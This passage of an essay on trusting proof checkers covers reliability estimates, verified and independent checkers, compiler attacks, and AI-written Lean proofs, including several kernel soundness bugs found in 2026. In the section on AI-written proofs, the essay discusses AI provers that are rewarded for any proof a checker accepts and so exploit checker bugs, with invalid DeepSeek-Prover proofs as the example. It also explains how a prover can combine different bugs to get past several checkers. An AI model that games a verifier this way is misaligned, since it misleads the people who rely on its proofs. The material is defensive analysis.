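A fallibilist accepts that risk and tries to estimate it, for the agent's own proofs as well as the machine's. The risk grows when reasoners pass a lemma along. Suppose that each link in a chain is 99 per cent reliable and that links fail independently. The probability that all twenty links work is

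0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each link in a chain of reasoning is 99 per cent reliable and links fail independently, the probability that all of them hold falls just below one half at 69 links. To keep that probability at 99 per cent for a chain of twenty, each link must be about 99.95 per cent reliable. The lemma may still be true if a link fails, so these figures are not the probability that it is true.

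For a short chain, whether the failures are independent affects reliability less than one might expect. The chain works between 80 per cent of the time, if the twenty failures never coincide, and 99 per cent of the time, if they always do.

One good check at the end can make up for most of the loss. Suppose the lemma arrives with its proof, which is valid in 82 per cent of cases, and a checker accepts every valid proof but also lets through one invalid proof in a hundred. The probability that an accepted proof is valid is then

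0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.01) ≈ 0.998.

Here independence is essential. If the checker has the same fault as the prover, it may accept exactly the proofs that it should reject.

David Hume argued in 1739 that consistent doubt of this kind destroys all belief. He reasoned that any estimate of one's own reliability is uncertain, as is the estimate of that uncertainty, and that each new doubt lowers the probability a little until nothing is left. His conclusion follows only if every new doubt lowers the probability, and uncertainty about an estimate need not lower it. Someone who thinks a prover is equally likely to be 98 per cent reliable or perfect should still give any one of its proofs a 99 per cent chance of being right.

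Fallibilism works well for slips in reasoning, because different reasoners tend to make different ones, but less well for errors in the axioms they share. If PA were unsound, a thousand provers that used it without error could all report the same false lemma, and their agreement would not reduce the risk. An agent can cite PA's long record without a known contradiction, but that is inductive evidence, and it supports consistency more directly than soundness.

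### Depending on other people

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much of what people know depends on evidence they do not have. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that mathematics also has papers with twenty authors who each understand only one part.

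Hardwig argued that if you have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reason to believe the claim, even if you could not follow the expert's reasons. It can then be irrational to insist on thinking for yourself. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or in such cases only the group knows them.

Alvin Goldman replied in 2001 that a layperson need not defer blindly, because they can compare experts' past records, credentials and interests, and see whether other experts agree. Lucas, for example, was right about two of the three numbers discussed earlier. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they judge at least partly for themselves, so a hundred followers who would repeat whatever their teacher said give no further reason to believe the teacher.

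In 1993, Burge proposed that a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In 1998, he argued that this kind of reliance can extend to computers, and that someone who accepts a computer's proof can know the theorem *a priori*, meaning that the warrant doesn't come from experience. The person sees the proof on a screen, but seeing it is only a means of receiving it.

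Elizabeth Fricker objected in 1994 that a general presumption of this kind invites gullibility, and that hearers have to watch for signs that a speaker is unreliable. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad writing used to be one such sign, because bad mathematicians also wrote badly, but that AI systems have broken that link. Burge's principle allows for this, because a reader who knows that a source is convincing whether or not it is right has a reason to check its claims instead of accepting its word.

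### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must differ, using a computer to go through far more cases than people could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of mathematics. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could do that here, so belief in the theorem depended partly on empirical evidence that the computer worked.

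Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius among Martian mathematicians. Simon first gives proofs the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to show, and the others accept them because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that trusting either was an appeal to authority.

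Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveying is not part of what makes it a proof. A computer gives them another way to check. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that people's confidence in those depends on experience of how reliable the person or machine doing them is. Someone who multiplies Cole's factors by hand relies on memory, on the marks on the page not changing, and on a record of getting such calculations right.

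Pollack sides partly with Tymoczko. He sees a fundamental difference between machine-checked mathematics, which depends on knowledge about the physical world, and informal mathematics, which he thinks needs none. Burge would deny that the physical facts are part of the warrant in either case. Pollack and Burge disagree about how to classify this knowledge, but an agent deciding whether to act must consider the chance of a fault either way.

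### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proof is a social process, and they used this account to oppose the plan to prove computer programs correct. They expected nobody to read or discuss such long, dull proofs, so the social process would never begin. Pollack replied that people can read and discuss a small checker, then use it to check every proof.

Readers have also accepted false proofs. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong. Checking worked much better for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. A reviewer found a serious flaw after Wiles announced it in 1993, and he spent another year repairing the proof.

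Expert readers sometimes cannot determine whether a proof is correct. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. As The Indian Express recounted in October 2026, referees worked on it for years and could not certify the whole proof. Hales then turned to formal checking by machine, which provided the assurance the referees could not, but took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

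Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, asked in the same newspaper whether a theorem counts as proven if nobody can understand the proof. She values a result for its intuition and techniques as well as its statement. An agent that only wants to know whether an action is safe can do without the intuition and techniques, but someone must still understand what "safe" means in the theorem.

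## Who checks the proof checker?

Pollack wants people to read the checker, but readers miss faults. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, a widely used proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The worst kind is a soundness bug, a programming error that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. Some designers therefore use a proof assistant to prove that a checker is correct. Others write several checkers for the same rules and compare the results.

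### What a verified checker can claim

A correctness proof for a checker can establish two different things. One is that the program follows its rules. For every statement φ,

if the program accepts a text as a proof of φ, then □φ.

The other is that the rules are sound:

if □φ, then φ.

PA can prove that a simple line-by-line checker for PA accepts only PA proofs. Whenever the checker accepts a line, the line is an axiom or follows from accepted lines by a rule, so an accepted text meets the definition of a proof. PA can carry out this argument by induction on the number of lines. Gödel's theorem does not restrict this claim about the program, because the claim doesn't imply that PA is consistent. The same claim would hold for a correct checker of an inconsistent system.

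An agent that relies on φ because a checker accepted it needs two claims to hold. The first is that the program accepts only proofs that follow the rules, and the second is that whatever the rules prove is true. The second claim is the reflection principle, so by Löb's theorem, proving it for every φ requires a stronger system or an extra assumption. Some verified checkers come with a proof of only the first claim.

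### HOL Light, verified in HOL Light

Harrison wrote HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic with a kernel of about 400 lines. In 2006 he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel. He interpreted statements of the logic as statements about sets and proved two theorems:

- Higher-order logic proves that higher-order logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- Higher-order logic with an added axiom, which provides a much larger infinite set, proves that ordinary higher-order logic is consistent.

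In both cases the proving system is stronger than the one it certifies, so neither theorem conflicts with Gödel's. Together, the two proofs still test nearly everything in the kernel. For example, if the rule for substituting one expression for another had been wrong, both proofs would have failed there.

The model was a description of the program, not the program itself, and it left out the mechanism for making definitions. It also omitted a feature of OCaml, the language of HOL Light, that at the time let a program overwrite the letters of existing text, so a user could rename a symbol inside a finished theorem.

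If HOL Light had a soundness bug, the verification could itself be an invalid proof that HOL Light wrongly accepted. But someone who writes a proof in good faith is unlikely to hit an unknown bug at exactly the step where the correctness claim fails. Repeating the work in another system makes this even less likely. Ramana Kumar and three colleagues later did so in HOL4 and also covered definitions.

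### Milawa's levels

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa (2009) starts from a small checker that accepts only elementary steps and extends it in stages. To add a level, the user:

1. writes a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as a whole piece of reasoning with "and", "or" and "not";
2. proves that whenever the new checker accepts φ, the original checker would accept some proof of φ;
3. has the current checker verify that proof;
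4. tells Milawa to use the new checker from then on.

There are eleven levels. The proofs that justify the second level use only elementary steps and are very long. Proofs for later levels build on the levels below, and at the top level a single step can stand for a long series of simplifications or an induction.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the claim made for each level is only that it proves nothing the original checker could not, rather than that Milawa's logic is sound. All eleven levels therefore have the same theorems. The step from "φ has an elementary proof" to φ uses the rule Harrison considered for procedures proved correct once, and that rule is safe if the logic is 1-consistent. The levels save labour, but an agent that doubts the bottom checker has no reason to trust the top one.

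In a 2015 paper, Davis and Magnus Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow that logic, and that the machine code of Jitawa, the program that runs the Lisp, executes it correctly. Together these results give a single theorem: when Milawa runs on Jitawa, it never reports a false statement as proved. It may still stop with an error, for example if memory runs out.

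This proof needs no assumption beyond HOL4's axioms, because higher-order logic is much stronger than Milawa's logic. Milawa's logic deals with finite Lisp objects and recursive functions, and its inductions use ordinals below Gentzen's ε₀. In higher-order logic, we can define truth for Milawa's statements and carry out the standard soundness argument. The reader still has to trust HOL4 and the processor description used in the machine-code proof.

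### Candle and MetaRocq

CakeML is a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. A proof in HOL4 shows that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should, except that it may run out of memory and stop early. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light built on CakeML.

Like other systems of the LCF design, Candle runs users' tactics next to the kernel. Its designers therefore had to prove that no user program can create an object of type "theorem" except through the kernel's functions. Their final theorem states that every theorem the running machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 uses higher-order logic too, so it cannot prove this outright. The proof assumes that a model of set theory with an infinite set exists, the kind of assumption Fallenstein and Kumar also made.

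MetaRocq, a project by Sozeau and colleagues, focuses on the program. Rocq treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so its kernel is a type checker. The kernel may have to calculate to compare two types, because a proof of a statement about 2 + 2, for instance, also counts as a proof of the same statement about 4. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved, also in Rocq, that it accepts an expression only if Rocq's written rules allow it. The 2020 version omitted some features, including the module system.

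They had to assume strong normalisation, which means that every calculation on a correctly typed expression ends. Strong normalisation implies that Rocq is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Rocq cannot prove it if Rocq is consistent. The proof about the checker needs this assumption because Rocq accepts only functions that always finish, and this checker always finishes only if the calculations do. A checker allowed to run forever on some inputs could do without the assumption.

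| Checker | Where the proof was done | What the proof covers | Assumption beyond that system's axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's core | HOL Light | A model of the kernel, and its rules | A larger infinite set, unless the verified logic lacks infinity |
| Milawa | HOL4 | Rules, source code and machine code | None |
| Candle | HOL4 | Rules, source code and machine code | A model of set theory with an infinite set |
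| MetaRocq | Rocq | The program's agreement with its rules | Strong normalisation |

### What trusting Lean's rules involves

Lean, the proof assistant behind the large mathematical library Mathlib, also treats proofs as expressions and statements as types. Its official kernel, the part that checks proofs, is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents Mario Carneiro's checker, the first complete alternative to that kernel for the current version, Lean 4. The new checker could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Because it is written in Lean, Carneiro could state theorems about it in Lean, and he went on to prove parts of it correct. Separately, the soundness of Lean's rules had been proved on paper but not yet formally.

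That proof on paper builds a model of Lean's logic out of sets. It assumes ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are large infinite sizes of the kind that Fallenstein and Kumar assumed. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that a type theory like Lean's can prove such a set theory consistent. So Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the extended set theory is.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory and receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Equiconsistency alone doesn't entitle the mathematician to believe the conjecture, because a system can be equiconsistent with a sound one and still prove falsehoods. Their theorem supplies the missing justification for statements in second-order arithmetic, the language of numbers and sets of numbers, by showing that Lean proves such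 a statement exactly when the extended set theory does.

The proof has two directions:

- Suppose the set theory proves φ. The proof needs only some finite number n of inaccessible cardinals, and Lean can build a model of ZFC with n of them. So φ holds in that model. The model's numbers match Lean's own, so φ holds for Lean's numbers too.
- Suppose Lean proves φ. With enough inaccessible cardinals, set theory can build Carneiro's model of the part of Lean that the proof used. So φ holds in that model, and hence for the numbers of set theory.

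Bresolin and Mamino used Lean to check the matching of numbers in the first direction. This step needs care because Lean can also build a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, and the numbers of that model do not match Lean's. The theorem covers much of mathematics, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, which second-order arithmetic cannot express.

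Lean arranges its types in levels called universes, and any one proof uses finitely many of them. For each fixed number of universes, set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals proves that this part of Lean is sound for statements of second-order arithmetic. By the theorem, Lean proves this too. So Lean can certify each of these parts separately for such statements, as PA certifies its finite fragments, but if Lean is consistent, it cannot certify them all in a single proof.

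### Lean checkers with a soundness proof

Two Lean checkers from 2026, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that covers the logical rules as well as the program. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof shows, relative to set theory, that the checkers cannot accept a false proof. The statement does not specify the set theory's axioms, but ZFC alone would not be enough for the whole of Lean's logic. Lean proves ZFC consistent, so if ZFC proved Lean consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

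A guarantee of this kind does not cover valid proofs, so a program that refused every input would satisfy it. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, includes 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. A checker may decline a test that uses features it does not support. In late November 2026, con-leche had rejected 94 of the invalid proofs, accepted 144 of the valid ones, and declined the other nine. con-ron had the same totals. The valid inputs that both declined included a complete library of proofs about Cedar, a language for access rules.

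Even with the guarantee, con-leche (a Lean program) and con-ron (a Rust program) checked Mathlib faster than the official kernel. The Arena measured 33.7 minutes of processor time for the official kernel, 17 for con-leche and under 10 for con-ron.

### Several checkers for the same rules

An independent checker offers some protection even if no checker has been proved correct. Lean can export a proof as a plain file that anyone can write a program to check, in keeping with the de Bruijn criterion. For high-risk cases such as prize competitions and unaligned AI, Lean's language reference recommends stating the theorem in a trusted environment and rechecking the exported proof with external checkers.

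The best-known of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Arena had five checkers when Breitner (2026) reported on it in February. He called three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda. By late November it had 36, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The Arena's first ranking criterion is how few invalid proofs a checker accepts.

Many of the invalid tests check for a specific mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* concerns the rule for defining functions on the natural numbers step by step. An exported file contains this rule, and a checker should work out the correct rule itself and compare the two. The test file contains a false rule, which gives a function the same value at every number as it has at zero. Addition defined this way would give 0 + 1 = 0, while the checker's built-in arithmetic gives 0 + 1 = 1, which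 is a contradiction. nanoda accepted the file until Bailey fixed the fault. According to the Arena's explanation, the mistake was comparing the imported rule with itself.

The official kernel would have caught that file, which is the argument for having several checkers. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. How much this helps depends on why the versions fail.

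Suppose each of three checkers would accept a certain kind of invalid proof with probability 1/1,000. If they fail independently, all three accept it with probability

(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000.

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something the checkers share, such as copied code or a misleading guide. All three then accept the proof with probability at least

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,

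which is 100,000 times worse. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same shared fault would not bring the figure below 1/10,000. If the three are copies of one program, the probability stays at 1/1,000.

Some of Lean's checkers are derived from others. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the package page for Lean4Lean, warns that the program derives directly from the C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Another entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch and stresses that it is not another copy. Even people who write a checker from scratch may learn the rules from the same guide, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by nanoda's author.

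The checkers' failures in the Arena's results cluster. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in total. Six of the nine accepted the same test, a flawed rule for a nested data type. If the 29 mistakes had fallen at random on the 97 invalid tests, the chance of any six checkers accepting the same one would have been at most about 7 in a million. Shared code explains part of this, since the names of the six suggest two pairs of closely related programs. But the six are written in five programming languages, so the overlap is probably also due to some rules being hard for everyone to get right.

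John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in 1986. They had 27 programmers write separate versions of one program to a common specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although the programmers had not shared code.

AI systems that write checkers could add another source of shared error. Ten kernels written by the same AI model might agree for reasons unrelated to whether the proof is valid. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the kernel as written entirely by an AI agent, Claude Code, and as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". However, the kernel accepted two of the invalid tests, including the one that five other checkers also accepted.

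Even fully independent checkers cannot reveal an unsound rule, because they all apply it. The soundness proofs address this problem. Using several implementations helps catch faults that a proof about one program leaves out, such as compiler bugs.

### The compiler and the machine

A correct source program can still turn into faulty machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could arrange this without leaving a trace in any source code. His target was the program that checks passwords, but a proof checker would do as well:

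1. Alter the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the proof checker, it adds an instruction to accept any proof containing a secret marker.
2. Add a second alteration, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both alterations.
3. Compile this source and install the resulting machine code as the new compiler.
4. Restore the original, innocent source.

From then on, anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets another altered compiler, and anyone who compiles the proof checker gets one that accepts the marker. Reading or verifying the source of either program does not reveal the alteration. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

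David A. Wheeler described a partial remedy in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second, unrelated compiler for the same language:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. Call the result X.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit by bit.

X will consist of different instructions from the suspect compiler, because another compiler produced it. But if the suspect compiler has not been altered, both are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The suspect compiler reproduces itself from its source, so Y should be identical to it. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alteration, Y will differ from it, unless the unrelated compiler inserts the same alteration.

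The test requires a compiler whose output depends only on its input. A match proves only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone must still read or verify the source. The second compiler may have faults, as long as they do not match the first one's, so the remedy again relies on independence. Compilers also commonly share parts. The standard Rust compiler and Clang, a popular C++ compiler, both generate machine code with a component called LLVM, so a fault in it could affect both a Rust checker and a C++ checker.

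Proofs that extend to machine code, like those for Milawa and Candle, remove the need to trust the checker's compiler. They still depend on the compiler used to build HOL4, the program that checked the proofs. They also assume that the processor behaves as specified. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in certain divisions. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Every copy of the chip had the same faulty table, so rerunning a calculation on a second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer.

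Other hardware faults affect single chips. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally calculated wrongly without warning. Rerunning a check on another machine catches most such faults, and using a different make of processor also guards against design mistakes.

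## How have proof checkers handled proofs written by AI systems?

Someone who writes a proof in good faith is unlikely to hit an unknown soundness bug in the checker, but an AI system trained on the checker's verdicts may hit one more often, because the training rewards any proof the checker accepts, even an invalid one. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) opened a discussion of AI-written proofs among Lean users, and one participant recalled a case from April 2025. The paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, included some invalid proofs because an old version of Lean could leave a gap in a proof without warning. Listing the axioms behind each theorem would have shown the gap.

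The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious", whatever the intentions of the people who release them. It describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

1. Look for the blue check marks in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted the theorem, given everything the file imports.
2. Print the axioms the theorem depends on. Lean has three standard ones, and a skipped proof or a custom assumption appears as an extra axiom.
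3. Replay the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches code that added a theorem without having it checked.
4. Run a program called comparator. The recipient supplies the statement in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is of the same statement and runs one or more kernels on it.

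In 2026, AI systems tested these defences by finding bugs in the checkers and by producing proofs too long for anyone to read.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

AI systems helped find two soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

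The second bug was more serious. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple procedure. Start with a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result. Starting from 6, this gives

6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and with no steps left out. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

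*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes much of the Lean developers' account. Three days after Kumar published the files, Kiran Gopinathan reduced them to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. The kernel had left out a check on one kind of data type. nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, and both programs accepted the proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

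Two different bugs in independent programs had become known within about a week of each other. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If he is right, the arrival of these models explains why two unrelated bugs were discovered so close together.

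The case also shows that the usual argument for several checkers needs a different calculation when the prover may be searching for bugs. The figure of one in a billion for three independent checkers assumed that a single kind of invalid proof had to get past all of them. A prover that searches for bugs can use a different one for each checker, provided that it can combine them in a single proof. What matters then is the probability that a checker has any bug the prover can find. If that probability is 1/10 for each of the three, independently, all three have such a bug with probability

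(1/10)³ = 1/1,000.

Adding checkers still helps, but much less than the one-in-a-billion figure suggests. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that this bug could be combined with unrelated ones in an external checker, and that it also worked against comparator. It advises anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file.

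Lean4Lean would not have helped, because it had the same bug as the official kernel. Its code for these data types was translated from the kernel's, so it had the same omission, a risk already noted on its package page.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so the case is not evidence that Lean is unusually fragile. The implausibility of the false theorem probably also helped people catch the problem. Most mathematicians believe the Collatz conjecture, so a disproof invites suspicion. A false proof of something they already believe might get less scrutiny.

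### Three more bugs and a short proof of Fermat

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three further soundness bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes how other checkers fared, and the table also includes the bugs from July.

| Fault in Lean | AI system involved | How other checkers fared |
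|---|---|---|
| A kernel fault open to programs in the same process | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| A missing check on a kind of data type | Unnamed | nanoda did not have the bug, but Lean4Lean did |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier ones | OpenAI internal models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A missing check on whether something is a statement | OpenAI internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof, but Lean4Lean probably did not have the bug |
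| A memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs | OpenAI internal models | Checkers that do not use that software were not affected |

None of the alternative checkers avoided all of the bugs. nanoda shared one and Lean4Lean shared another. The memory fault suggests a further risk for checkers written in Lean, because even if their authors have verified the code carefully, they run on the same software as the official kernel.

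All three September bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so they mattered to people checking proofs from an untrusted source but not to mathematicians checking only their own work. The developers also added checks as a precaution. Among other things, Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Two checkers that shared an old copy of GMP could both have accepted the same false result.

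Another fault, outside the kernel, produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review. The compiled version of a text-handling function behaved differently from the function's definition in Lean. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom, so this difference was enough to derive a contradiction.

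The first of the four checks missed the false proof, because the editor showed its blue check marks beside it. The second check exposed the shortcut, because the list of axioms included a fourth, which named the compiled calculation. The developers fixed the memory problem that caused the fault about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

Using the shortcut can be legitimate. According to a participant in the discussion that Rute opened, the AI company Harmonic used it in its solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Kim Morrison checked each use by hand and found them acceptable. But anyone who allows the shortcut must also trust Lean's compiler.

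Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in eleven days. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to lead a human effort to write such a proof, compiled and checked the code. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the main news was that an AI system could translate such a proof into Lean.

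### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This time there was no earlier proof to translate. Mint (2026) reports that he published a four-page note and the Lean code, and wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The work had filled more than 250,000 pages, which would take over 13 years to read at 50 pages a day.

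The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This would put tight limits on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a smooth estimate.

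The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. They applied four criteria:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

A post on the Xena Project blog had set out these criteria on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have tailored them to his proof.

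### Is it the right theorem?

Checkers cannot decide whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to define some complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Alpöge instead used a definition already in Mathlib. It amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

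In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. Every function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value to ζ(1), which mathematicians leave undefined. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement.

Suppose the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis were changed to begin "for every real number s". The zeta function's only real zeros are the negative even numbers, which the definition excludes, so the altered statement would be true but would not cover the zeros that interest mathematicians. Every checker would accept its proof, which needs only long-known facts, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

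Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version, and it was public before Alpöge's proof existed. In December 2025 Elliot Glazer, a participant in Rute's discussion, already thought that people had examined it thoroughly, and he imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of it.

Submitted code can change the meaning of even a correct definition. Lean lets users redefine notation, including the symbols for basic operations, so a theorem can look like a famous conjecture but mean something different. The communities therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file exactly.

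This comparison relies on Mathlib being the official version. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked this, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries matched the official copies byte for byte.

Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which give information about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. The communities' certificate mentions only the Riemann Hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) why the five formal statements express the intended results. Anyone relying on the more general theorem should read that explanation or work through the definitions.

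Most theorems are harder to match to their formal statements than this one. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow distinguished a well-known conjecture from a technical lemma in somebody's paper. He thought the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lemma matches the one in the paper, even with a cooperative author. A famous conjecture needs only one careful translation, which many people can inspect.

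Even the informal statement of a problem may not capture what people want to know. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Scientific American reported that it solves the problem as written. But the method relies on a force acting on the fluid, which many experts do not imagine as part of the problem, and it is unclear whether the proof can work without it. A perfect translation of the written problem into Lean would not settle whether this solution answers the question the experts had in mind.

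### Does the proof hold?

Alpöge's code consists of 175,187 separate files. Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof. The communities ran their final checks on this export, which contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Sutherland completed most of his checks on the day of the announcement. The modules compiled without errors, and the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers then went through the proof:

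| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted all |
| Lean4Lean | 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted all, including five that needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda | The full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | The full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
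| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The full export | Declined, because they did not support one data type in the proof |

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor can run alongside others. nanoda used at most about 37 hours of thread time, assuming all 80 threads were busy throughout. The checker for the Pythagorean triples problem needed about 16,000 hours of processor time. A proof full of general lemmas can be far too long for a person to check, but a computer can still check it much faster than a proof that goes through a million cases.

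Neither of the two entries that declined the proof found an error in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron among the successful checkers the following day. These two checkers are especially valuable here because any hidden bug would have to lie in something their soundness proof does not cover, such as the compiler or the machine.

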